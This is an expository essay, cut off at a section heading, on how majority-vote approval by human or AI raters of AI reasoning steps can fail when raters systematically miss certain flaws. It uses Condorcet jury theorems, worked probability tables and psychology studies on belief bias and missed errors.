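# Majority approval when raters are systematically wrong on hard reasoning

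## Majority approval and the competence condition

Majority approval is a method for judging the reasoning of AI systems. Several raters, who can be people or other AI systems, each approve or reject a piece of a system's written reasoning, and the piece counts as sound if more than half of them approve. This piece, called an item, can be a single step, a proof or a whole chain of steps. An item is sound if its reasoning is valid and flawed if it contains an error, regardless of its final answer. Developers use the verdicts to grade or train a system, so if a majority approves a flawed item during training, the system can learn to repeat the error.

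The case for asking many raters instead of one rests on jury theorems, a family of mathematical results that began with the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Under certain conditions, a majority is more reliable than a single rater, and the majority of a very large panel is almost never wrong. One condition is that raters are right more often than wrong. If most raters overlook a certain kind of error, a larger panel is more likely to approve it.

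Votes and labels like these already shape AI systems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model (a model that scores another model's output) on 800,000 human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. With feedback on steps, their system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems and clearly outperformed systems that got feedback on results alone. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), an AI verifier looks for faults in whole proofs, and its verdicts help train the model that writes the proofs. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes training on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of a panel of several other models. On the MATH-500 problems, this recovered about 81% of the gain from training on the true answers, though the panel voted on final answers and not on steps.

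Checking the final answer takes less work and is informative where a reliable answer key exists, but it can miss bad reasoning. One common automatic method samples several continuations from a given step and marks the step as correct if at least one of them reaches the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that the model may fix an error later on, so the flawed step is marked correct. Proofs have no final answer to look up. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, using feedback on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and feedback on steps elsewhere, for instance in education, where the reasoning is part of what the student wants. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)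 treats recognizing right answers and detecting wrong steps as separate properties and asks developers to report both.

Judging steps is slow, however. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of step labels on very hard mathematics, annotators with mostly graduate-level training spent over 500 hours, and their labels went through three rounds of review. Few projects can do that for every item. The obvious alternative is to pool the votes of cheaper raters and justify this with Condorcet's theorem.

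### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

The competence of a rater is the probability that the rater's verdict on an item is correct. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, list what Condorcet assumed about his voters. They vote independently of one another, and they all have the same competence $p$. A simple majority decides between exactly two alternatives, one of which is correct, and before the vote neither alternative is the more likely one. With an odd number $n$ of voters, a majority takes $m=(n+1)/2$ votes, and the probability that the majority is right is

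$$P_n=\sum_{h=m}^{n}\binom{n}{h}\,p^h(1-p)^{n-h}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $h$ of the $n$ voters are right, and the sum runs over every $h$ large enough to win.

The competence condition is the premise that $p$ exceeds one half. If it holds and $p$ is below 1, $P_n$ rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. The rise can be fast. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) note in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that at a competence of 0.8, a panel of 13 is right more than 99% of the time. If $p$ is exactly one half, $P_n$ stays at one half, and if $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ falls with every added pair and approaches 0.

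The law of large numbers explains why a larger panel makes the majority more accurate when $p$ is above one half and less accurate when it is below. Independent votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, so as they accumulate, the share of correct votes settles near $p$. The majority is then right if that share is near 60% and wrong if it is near 40%. Adding raters reduces the random scatter around $p$, and when $p$ is below one half, the majority can be right only because of that scatter.

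The law of large numbers gives the limit but not the steady movement towards it. For that, Kirstein and v. Wangenheim (2010), in *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error*, give the exact change when a panel of $k=2h+1$ grows by two:

$$P_{k+2}-P_k=(2p-1)\binom{k}{h}\,p^{h+1}(1-p)^{h+1}.$$

Adding two raters changes the majority verdict only when the original panel is split by one vote and both new raters side with the minority. The change corrects the verdict if the new raters are right and introduces an error if they are wrong. Every factor in the formula except $2p-1$ is positive, so whether the additional raters raise or lower the majority's accuracy depends only on whether $p$, each rater's probability of being right, is above or below one half.

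When each rater is right with probability 0.40, adding raters makes the majority less accurate. The majority is right with probability 0.352 with three raters and 0.317 with five, falling to about 25% with 11 and about 2% with 101. A typical vote on the 101-rater panel is about 60 to 41 for the wrong verdict, which looks like a comfortable majority.

A vote count alone doesn't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund use the theorem to infer voters' competence from the vote. If 60% of voters support one side and 40% the other, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and choosing between the two requires information beyond the tally. Suppose 60% of a large panel approves a step in a proof. The step could be sound and the raters right 60% of the time, or it could be flawed and the raters right 40% of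 the time.

### Three meanings of "below chance"

A rater can make two different mistakes, passing a flawed item or rejecting a sound one. A single number for competence doesn't distinguish between them, though the difference matters a great deal for reasoning. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet implicitly gave both mistakes the same probability. He did see that one mistake can be worse than the other and that the two may therefore require different majorities, according to Kirstein and v. Wangenheim, but he did not pursue the case where they differ in frequency.

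Raters are unlikely to be right equally often about sound and flawed reasoning. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, regard asymmetry as the normal case, since one of two alternatives is usually easier to recognise as correct than the other. A juror may find guilt easier to establish than innocence, or the reverse. With written reasoning, flawed work is probably harder to judge correctly, because a rater who finds no fault approves by default, while rejecting a flawed step requires finding what is wrong with it.

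So competence needs two rates. The detection rate $d$ is the probability that a rater rejects a flawed item, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the probability that a rater rejects a sound one. If a share $s$ of the items is sound, a rater's overall accuracy is

$$s(1-f)+(1-s)d.$$

Calling raters "below chance" could mean that their detection rate is below one half, that their overall accuracy is below one half, or that they reject flawed items less often than sound ones ($d<f$). These conditions have different consequences. The table gives four invented sets of raters, with 80% of the items sound in each case.

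| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Overall accuracy | What is below chance | A very large panel... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | detection only | approves everything |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 | accuracy only | rejects everything |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | detection, also against false alarms | approves everything |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | all of them | gets every item wrong |

The bottom row is Condorcet's own reversal, with a competence of 0.4 on both kinds of item. In the second row, raters are also wrong more often than right, but a large vote rejects every item, whether flawed or sound. An overall accuracy below one half guarantees that at least one of the two rates is on the wrong side of one half, but does not determine which one.

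Whether a large panel approves a flawed item depends on the detection rate, not on the false-alarm rate or the proportion of sound items. Suppose each rater independently rejects a given flawed item with probability $d$. As the panel grows, the share of rejections settles near $d$, so the majority approves the item if $d$ is below one half. If every flawed item has a detection rate below one half, a large enough panel approves them all.

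The top row is the dangerous one, because it looks so respectable. Raters approve 90% of sound steps and reject 40% of flawed ones. With 80% of the steps sound, each rater is right on 72% of all steps by approving sound ones and on another 8% by catching flaws, which makes 80%. They are four times as likely to reject a flawed step as a sound one. Most people who ran a screening test for raters would hire them. Put them on panels of growing size, and this happens:

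| Raters | Sound steps approved | Flawed steps rejected | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 24.7% | 84.9% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 80.4% |

As the panel grows, overall accuracy improves at first because the panel rejects fewer sound steps by accident. That gain soon runs out, and accuracy then falls as the panel misses more flawed steps. In the limit, the panel approves everything and scores 80%, the same as one rater, but it catches no flaws, while one rater catches two in five. The panel's approval is then no evidence that a step is sound. A single rater's approval lowers the chance that a step is flawed from 20% to about 14%, but majority approval by a thousand of these raters leaves it at 20%.

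Kirstein and v. Wangenheim prove that this is the general pattern. If both error probabilities are at most one half and at least one is strictly smaller, Condorcet's conclusions survive. If one of them exceeds one half, none of his three claims holds in general: a panel need not beat one rater, a bigger panel need not beat a smaller one, and accuracy need not approach 1. All this is compatible with raters whose votes carry real information. For raters with $f<d<\tfrac12$, their formula for the best panel size can be written as

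$$h^*=\ln\!\left[T\,\frac{1-2d}{1-2f}\right]\Big/\ln\!\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{d(1-d)}\right],$$

where $T$ is the ratio of flawed to sound items, multiplied by the cost of passing a flawed item relative to the cost of rejecting a sound one. Round $h^*$ down to a whole number, double it and add one. (If $h^*$ is negative, the best panel is a single rater.) For the raters above, with both mistakes equally costly, $T$ is 0.25 and $h^*$ is 2.83, so the best panel has five members, in agreement with the table. If passing a flaw costs four times as much as rejecting a sound step, the best size drops to three. A developer who cares more about missed flaws should want a smaller panel of these raters, so long as the majority rule stays in place. A quota other than one half could do better, since flawed steps draw 40% rejections and sound ones only 10%.

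Dietrich and Spiekermann repeat a standard reply to worries about incompetent voters, which is that judgment systematically worse than random is unstable, because a voter who finds out about it can reverse every verdict and become competent. This works for the bottom row of the first table, where reversal turns a detection rate of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60 into 0.60 and 0.40. It doesn't work for the top row, where raters who reversed every verdict would reject 90% of the sound steps and their accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%. They would have to reverse their verdicts on the flawed steps only, which would require them to know already which steps were flawed.

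### Averages over raters and averages over items

So far all raters have been equally competent, but real panels mix experts with people who are guessing. Whether the majority of a large mixed panel is likely to be correct depends on the raters' average competence on the item. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, credit this result to Philip Boland and to Owen, Grofman and Feld, who published it separately in 1989. Let $p_i$ be the competence of rater $i$ and $\bar p$ the average over the panel. If votes are independent, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the panel grows when $\bar p$ stays above one half by a fixed margin, and approaches 0 when $\bar p$ stays below one half by a fixed margin, however competence is distributed among the raters.

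Suppose a proof contains a subtle flaw. Thirty per cent of the raters are experts in the area and detect it with probability 0.95, and the other 70% detect it with probability 0.25. The average is $0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.25=0.46$, so a majority of a large panel usually approves the proof, even though each expert is almost sure to object. Even a panel of three can do worse than one expert. One expert catches the flaw 95% of the time, but adding two of the weaker raters and taking a majority vote lowers this to 42%, because the expert now needs at least one of them to agree. In a panel of 101 with 30 experts, the majority catches the flaw less than 14% of the time.

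The majority would be correct somewhat more often, about 20% of the time, if all 101 raters had the same middling competence. Unequal raters with the same average produce less scatter in the total vote, because the experts nearly always vote correctly and the others mostly vote incorrectly. When the average is below one half, the majority is correct only if the number of correct votes lands far enough above its expected value to pass half, and less scatter makes that less likely. Owen and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the average is very close to one half, distributing a given total competence equally gives the majority its best chance of being correct when the average is below one half and its worst chance when the average is above.

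In a small panel, the majority can be right more often than not even when average competence is below one half. Two raters with competence 0.72 and a third who is always wrong average 0.48, yet their majority is right 51.8% of the time. The reverse can also happen. Competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time. Grofman and colleagues show that the majority of an odd-sized panel can be more likely right than wrong only if average competence exceeds $\sqrt2/3$, or about 0.471, and only a panel of three can manage this with an average that low. When average competence is exactly one half, the probability that a large panel's majority is right depends on how competence is distributed among the raters and can fall anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61.

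Sufficiently high average competence guarantees the majority's accuracy in the limit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that it does not guarantee steady improvement as the panel grows. If the new members are much weaker than the old ones, the panel can get worse before it eventually gets better. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier work on committees, where the best size is sometimes finite and modest. Adding forty crowd workers to a panel of three specialists is therefore not guaranteed to improve it, even if each worker is slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

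People far more readily quote a second average, taken over items, such as a rater's score on a test set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses a voter's general competence as a weighted average of the voter's competence under each specific set of circumstances. A voter with a respectable average can still be usually wrong in some circumstances. But a panel votes on one item at a time, and each item has its own $\bar p$.

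This applies even within the class of flawed items. Suppose half of the flaws are arithmetic slips, which raters detect with probability 0.9, and half are missing cases in an argument, which they detect with probability 0.3. The detection rate over all flaws is 0.6, which seems to meet the competence condition. But a large panel catches every slip and none of the missing cases. It finds half of the flaws, while a single rater finds 60%, and the flaws it misses are all of one type.

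An item is misleading if raters are more likely to be wrong than right about it. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on such an item, at least when their votes are independent. Common causes, such as shared training, can push many verdicts the same way. In later jury theorems, which allow for this, the result depends on how often raters face misleading items compared with easy ones. Finding out whether a given flaw is misleading requires many raters on the same item and someone who already knows that the flaw is there. One rater's record over many items is of little use for this.

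## The view that raters are right often enough

On the optimistic view of majority approval, some items mislead raters but most do not, so adding raters improves the verdicts on average across the items a panel will see. If this is right, a developer with thousands of steps to grade and no other way of checking them would have reason enough to add raters.

### Tendency to competence

The best formal defence of this view comes from political philosophy. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) treat the question put to a group as a random draw from the class of questions it might face, so that competence varies with the draw. They do not require competence to exceed one half every time. They require a tendency to competence: competence lies a given distance above one half at least as often as it lies the same distance below. For every $\varepsilon$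 between 0 and one half,

$$\Pr\left(p=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)\;\ge\;\Pr\left(p=\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right).$$

A competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49. For a continuous distribution, the same comparison applies to the density. Dietrich and Spiekermann also assume that everyone is equally competent on any one question and that votes are independent once the question is fixed.

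An item is easy if competence on it exceeds one half and neutral if it is exactly one half; all others are misleading. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy, averaged over items, never falls as an odd-sized panel grows, and it approaches

$$\Pr(\text{easy})+\tfrac12\Pr(\text{neutral}).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the competence-sensitive jury theorem. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, applied to each kind of item separately. A huge panel gets the easy items right and the misleading ones wrong, and on neutral items it does no better than chance.

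Why accuracy rises on the way there is less obvious, but when competence takes only a few values a short argument is enough. Write $P_n(p)$ for the probability that a majority of $n$ raters with competence $p$ is right. For odd $n$, $P_n(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$ and $P_n(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)$ add up to 1. An item with competence 0.7 and an item with competence 0.3 therefore average one half between them, whatever the size of the panel. Only the surplus of items on the upper side makes a difference. If $w(\varepsilon)$ is that surplus, $\Pr(p=\tfrac12+\varepsilon)-\Pr(p=\tfrac12-\varepsilon)$, then

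$$\Pr(\text{majority correct})=\tfrac12+\sum_{\varepsilon>0}w(\varepsilon)\left[P_n\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)-\tfrac12\right].$$

Tendency to competence means that no surplus is negative. By Condorcet's theorem, every bracket grows toward one half as $n$ increases, except at a competence of 1, where the bracket is always one half.

In a class where 70% of the items are easy, 10% neutral and 20% misleading, with rater competences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, the condition holds because a competence of 0.8 is more common than one of 0.2.

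| Raters | Easy items right | Neutral items right | Misleading items right | All items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 50% | 10.4% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 50% | 5.8% | 72.1% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 50% | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 0% | 75.0% |

The limit is $0.70+0.05=0.75$, however many raters are added. If competence on the easy items were only 0.6, the limit would be the same, but the panel would approach it more slowly. Raising the limit requires changing the shares by making misleading items easy. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore think their theorem restores the importance of education, which Condorcet's version made look dispensable. Adding voters can also improve accuracy only slightly. In one of their illustrations, competence is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on 10%, 20%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5% of problems, respectively. One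 voter is then right 57% of the time and an unlimited crowd 65%.

Tendency to competence requires more than a majority of easy items. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe voters who are right with probability 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.49 on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls towards 50% as the group grows. The condition fails because competence is 0.49 on half of the problems and never 0.51. They regard the example as artificial, since realistic distributions spread over the whole range or over a regular grid.

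Such a case may not be so artificial for raters of reasoning. The raters in the previous section who approved 90% of sound steps and rejected 40% of flawed ones have a competence of 0.9 on four fifths of the steps and 0.4 on the rest. Their accuracy peaked with five raters and then fell because there were no steps with a competence of 0.6 to balance those at 0.4. Competence would vary more across real steps, but the problem remains if most values below one half are just below it and most values above one half are far above it. The condition depends on the shape of the distribution, so a high average score on a test set does not establish that it holds.

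### Common causes and Dietrich's dilemma

The theorem needs votes to be independent only once the item is fixed. Condorcet wanted a stronger form of independence, but Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why it fails even if voters never communicate. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists don't talk to each other, but they all read the same bank balance sheets, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. The weather could also give all of them a headache. Any of these common causes can make many economists wrong together.

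Raters of a proof can make mistakes that have common causes. They read the same text, may have learned the same methods from the same textbooks, and may all be tired by the same interface. One rater's poor sleep is a private cause, since it affects only that rater's vote. The remedy for correlated mistakes comes from a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if events do not influence one another, any correlation between them comes from common causes and disappears once those causes are held fixed. Given the exact text, the shared training and the shared interface, one rater's mistake gives no further information about whether the next rater will make one.

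Holding all this fixed supports independence but undermines the argument for competence, as Dietrich (2008) explains in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, using judges as the example. The argument for competence is that cases with badly misleading evidence are exceptions, so a judge is right more often than wrong. The argument for independence is that, given the evidence and the deliberation in a case, nothing is left that could tie the judges' votes together. Each argument is reasonable, but Dietrich writes that "one cannot have it both ways", because the argument for competence is about a case drawn at random from a large class, while the argument for independence is about one fixed case.

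If the step is drawn at random, raters may well be right more often than wrong, but their votes are correlated. If 99 of 100 raters have voted wrongly on a step, something about it is probably misleading, and the hundredth rater is probably wrong too. If we hold the step and every common cause of the votes fixed, the votes become independent. But the raters' competence, meaning their probability of voting correctly, may then be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a developer can't tell where. Most raters will approve a step that looks plausible, so their competence is high if the step is valid and low if it isn't. Finding out which requires knowing whether the step is valid, and that is what the vote was meant to settle. Dietrich suggests that establishing competence on a given problem might even be harder than solving it.

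He adds that enlarging the group may not improve accuracy much. If raters share all the relevant evidence, holding it fixed removes most of the randomness from their votes, and their competence on a given problem may be close to 1 or close to 0. Everyone who reads a proof has the same evidence. In the extreme case, where every rater is certain to be right on the same 75% of items and certain to be wrong on the rest, the tendency to competence holds and the theorem applies, but a majority of a thousand raters scores 75%, the same as a single rater.

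The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one possible solution, in which each new member brings new evidence. Doctors could each run a separate test on a patient, and chemists could each repeat an experiment. Raters can sometimes do this too, for instance by testing an algebraic identity on numbers they choose themselves. This helps only if the tests don't share a hidden weakness. An identity that fails only for a few unusual values will pass nearly everyone's test. Raters who only read the same proof add interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence.

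Goodin and Estlund discuss a principle of charity, on which we normally presume that other people are more likely to be right than wrong. If a large electorate splits 70 to 30, a charitable observer finds it hard to believe that each voter had a 0.3 chance of being right, and settles on 0.7. A wider margin is then more reassuring, up to a point. When the US Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution by 88 to 2, neither a 0.98 nor a 0.02 chance of being right was credible. Goodin and Estlund think it more likely that the senators all relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's fabrications. Near-unanimous approval of a proof could also mean that the raters were all misled by the same thing.

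The optimist can accept the dilemma, because the competence-sensitive theorem depends only on the distribution of items. Its conclusion is about the average over a class of items, so the choice of class matters. In the example with a limit of 0.75, suppose that a quarter of all items are flawed, consisting of every misleading item and half of the neutral ones. A very large panel then approves 90% of the flawed items, and its overall accuracy is 75%, the same as approving every item unread. If a developer already knows that a class of items misleads raters, the theorem gives no support for voting on that class, because a rater is less than 50% likely to judge any item in it correctly.

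### The coin argument

Optimists therefore need a reason to think that misleading items are rare. The boldest reason would be that no item has to be misleading, since a rater who knows nothing about a step can toss a coin and be right half the time. Goodin and Estlund acknowledge that some might find it hard to imagine how even wholly uninformed people could be systematically worse than random. But they reply that voters can be worse than random if they all rely on the same misleading sources, which leave them misinformed rather than just uninformed.

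Tossing a coin helps raters who know when to do it. In the example above, if every rater tossed a coin on the misleading items and judged the others as before, the limit would rise from 0.75 to 0.85. Tossing a coin on every item would lower it to 0.50. If raters could pick out the misleading items, they would do better to reverse their verdicts on them, which would raise the limit to 0.95. But both methods require raters to know where the errors lie, and a misleading step usually looks like a sound one.

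Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose a share $c$ of the raters recognises that an item is treacherous and tosses coins, while the rest keep their competence of 0.2. Average competence on the item is

$$0.2(1-c)+0.5c=0.2+0.3c,$$

which stays below one half until every rater tosses. With nine raters in ten tossing coins it is 0.47, and a large enough panel is still almost certain to be wrong. Coins can weaken a wrong majority, but they cannot produce a right one. If the raters who recognise the trap reverse their verdicts instead, average competence is $0.2+0.6c$ and passes one half as soon as they are more than half of the panel.

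Careful reasoning doesn't guarantee that a rater does better than a coin flip either. Cato (2025), in *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, models voters who correctly update their beliefs on information that isn't misleading. Two states, L and R, are equally likely. A voter receives signal A with probability 0.3 in state L and 0.1 in state R, and otherwise receives signal B. The best response is to vote for L after A and for R after B. Voters who do this are right 90% of the time in state R but only 30% of the time in state L.

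This can be read as a model of checking, where L is a flawed step, R is a sound one, and A is the experience of spotting an apparent error. A rater who spots nothing should put the probability of a flaw at $0.7/(0.7+0.9)$, or about 44%, and approve. The rater is right 60% of the time overall, so has no reason to flip a coin instead. Yet a very large panel of such raters approves every step, flawed or sound, and is right only 50% of the time, which Cato notes is also how often random voters would be right. On flawed steps alone, the random voters do better. So an item can be misleading, in the sense that raters are usually wrong about it, just because its error is hard to see, even if it contains nothing deceptive. Cato compares this to a patient with a fever who wonders about COVID-19 and checks for a loss of taste or smell. In his figures, only 10% of infected people have that symptom, so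 most infected people who checked for it would conclude that they are not infected.

Cato gives the two states equal probability, but the result is starker when flaws are less common. If only 20% of steps are flawed, a rater who spots an apparent error should put the probability of a real one at $0.06/(0.06+0.08)$, or 43%. A rater who only wants to be right as often as possible would then approve everything, and would score 80% instead of the 78% that comes from trusting the signals. The coin argument omits the possibility that a detection rate of zero can be the best policy for a rater whom the developer rewards for overall accuracy.

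### Whether checking is easier than producing

A more modest hope is that misleading items become rare if raters judge small enough pieces. Checking a short step should be easier than producing it. Someone who would never have thought of a clever substitution can still multiply it out and see that it works. Lightman and colleagues could hardly have afforded to collect 800,000 step labels if judging a step took as much work as solving the problem.

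Raters of mathematics also have an advantage over jurors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence in a trial can fail to settle whether a defendant is guilty, while logical facts always settle whether a mathematical conjecture is true. In principle, a rater with enough time and skill could check whether any step of a proof is valid. The Encyclopedia adds that a group can still get the answer wrong, because people may fail to recognise a truth available to them.

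Majority voting on short items also keeps raters' occasional mistakes from causing sound proofs to be rejected. Suppose a sound proof has 50 steps and each rater mistakenly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, independently at each step. A single rater approves all 50 steps only about 0.5% of the time, but if 11 raters vote on each step, the majority approves all 50 about 98.5% of the time. If one step contains an error that each rater detects with probability 0.6, a panel of 11 rejects that step 75% of the time and a panel of 101 rejects it 98% of the time. This is the strongest practical case for majority approval, but it depends on each rater being more likely than not to detect the error.

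The claim that checking is easier than producing does not establish that raters detect errors more than half the time, which the competence condition requires. Suppose each rater could have produced a given step 5% of the time and notices an error in it 40% of the time. Checking is far easier for them than producing, but a large panel deciding by majority still approves the error. Checking can also be slow. *Hard2Verify* required 500 hours of annotation.

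The familiar examples of easy checking also tend to involve sound steps. A rater can confirm a valid substitution by multiplying it out, but may also accept an invalid one that fails only for negative numbers if they test only positive ones. Showing that raters are right often enough requires evidence about how well they check flawed steps in particular, for each common kind of flaw.

Some flaws also cannot be found by looking at any single step. If a proof covers even numbers and odd primes but forgets the other odd numbers, each step may follow from the ones before it until the conclusion claims to cover every case. Raters who see one step at a time may be right to approve every step before the conclusion, but they can catch the error there only by remembering what the whole argument was supposed to cover, which means they are no longer checking a short item.

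## The view that raters share their mistakes

Condorcet did not expect voters to meet his condition on every question. In the preliminary discourse to his *Essai* of 1785, he warns that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that on many matters its members will probably combine great ignorance with many prejudices. On many questions each voter will then be right less than half the time, so a larger assembly will be more likely to make a false decision. He concludes that it can be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people.

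The warning depends more on prejudice than on ignorance, since a prejudice pulls many voters toward the same wrong answer. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet repeatedly ranks voters' enlightenment above every other structural factor in a vote. He also considered voters who influence one another and voters whose chance of being right varies between decisions. Readers of Keith Baker's English selection from the *Essai* can easily miss this, because Baker left out the entire 28-page summary of that part.

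Pessimists about majority approval think that hard reasoning is full of questions like the ones Condorcet worried about. They do not need to assume that raters copy each other. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) discuss how voting in blocks reduces the effective number of voters toward the number of blocks. If 100 raters follow five leaders in equal blocks, their majority is only as reliable as a majority of those five. When the leaders are usually right, this loses most of the benefit of having a large panel. When everyone has a competence of 0.4, though, copying helps, because a small panel of such voters is right more often than a large one.

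Copying therefore makes a panel effectively smaller, but it doesn't make a panel of good raters usually wrong. The majority is wrong only when most raters are wrong about the same item, which can happen even if they have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a shared language, shared concepts and a shared methodology among the common causes of votes. A habit of thought that nearly everyone has would also be a common cause.

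### Errors that nobody notices

One way to do worse than a coin is to approve by default, so that an unnoticed error counts as a vote for the step. To reject the step, a rater has to read the faulty inference closely, see what is wrong with it, and be sure enough of the objection to act on it. If these happen with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, each given the one before, the detection rate is

$$0.8\times0.7\times0.8=0.448.$$

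The rater is more likely than not to succeed at each stage but still misses the error more than half the time. A panel of 101 such raters, deciding by majority vote, would catch it only about 15% of the time.

People can miss an error even when they have the knowledge to correct it. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The false detail fits the rest of the sentence well enough that readers answer the question without checking it. Similarly, a reader who can recite a theorem's conditions could miss that a proof applies the theorem to a function that doesn't quite satisfy them.

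Raters probably miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Searching a picture is very different from checking an argument, and even when targets were rare, people found about 70% of them, well above half. But a rater who has approved forty sound steps in a row is in a similar position to someone who has searched many pictures in a row without a target.

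Default approval lowers the detection rate without making raters reject sound steps. Things are worse when the error itself attracts approval.

### Wrong answers that attract people

The standard example is a puzzle from Frederick's *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? It costs 5 cents. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Frederick gave this puzzle and two similar ones to 3,428 people, most of them students. A third got none right, and only 17% got all three.

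Checking the 10-cent answer takes only one addition, but many people don't do it because nothing about the answer prompts them to. This weakens the hope that small, easily checked steps will keep raters' accuracy above one half, since ease of checking helps only if people check. If an AI system wrote "$1.10 minus $1.00 leaves 10 cents for the ball," many raters would already have that answer in mind and could easily take the agreement as confirmation.

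Frederick's participants solved problems themselves, whereas raters judge someone else's solution. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used a task closer to rating in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*. They gave students short arguments, each with two premises and a conclusion, and told them to accept a conclusion only if it followed necessarily from the premises. Half of the arguments were valid, and both the valid and invalid arguments included some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones.

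One of the invalid arguments with a believable conclusion runs as follows. No addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world and cheap ones were harmless, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. Averaged over three experiments, students accepted the four kinds of argument at these rates:

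| Argument | Accepted | Verdict of a large panel at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% | approves, correctly |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% | approves, correctly |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% | approves, wrongly |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | rejects, correctly |

The last column assumes independent votes and the same acceptance rate for every argument of a kind, which real arguments won't match exactly. The third row is the strongest single piece of evidence for the pessimist's view. Students detected only 29% of these invalid arguments, and a panel of 11 would reject one only about 7% of the time. Averaging over both kinds of invalid argument hides this low detection rate. The average is about 60%, because students were very good at rejecting invalid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved.

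The students also rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 44% of the time, more often than they rejected invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If an argument is one of these two kinds, a rejection is therefore evidence that it is valid. A tendency to approve arguments by default wouldn't produce this pattern alone.

Psychologists disagree about why people accept invalid arguments that have believable conclusions. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argue that a believable conclusion mainly makes people readier to call an argument valid, and does not make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The distinction matters a good deal for how to fix a panel of raters, but a simple majority approves the invalid argument under either explanation.

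Raters of AI reasoning often face believable conclusions. An AI system can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by a bad argument, and a rater who knows the answer is right is in much the same position as a student judging a syllogism about cigarettes with a believable conclusion. The students in these experiments were not specialists. A trained mathematician would presumably do better on syllogisms, but it is less clear how much better they would do at checking a 40-line proof of a theorem that everyone in the field already believes.

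Money and experience don't reliably remove a shared intuition. Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, followed American football fans who wagered more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a point spread, so a bet on the favourite won only if the favourite won by more than a stated number of points. The researchers used spreads that disadvantaged favourites, so the underdog was usually the better bet. The crowd kept choosing favourites, even when the bettors knew the spreads were unfavourable, and did so more as the season went on.

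When fans estimated the difference in points themselves, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. So the fans had useful knowledge about the teams, but whether the crowd's predictions reflected it depended on how the researchers asked. Bettors who had to choose a side probably answered the easier question of which team was better. Raters may likewise judge whether a step sounds right instead of whether it follows. Football has an element of luck that logic lacks, so the effect may not be the same size for proofs. But the study gives reason to doubt that warning raters about a bias, or giving them more practice, will be enough.

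### Confidence and the size of the majority

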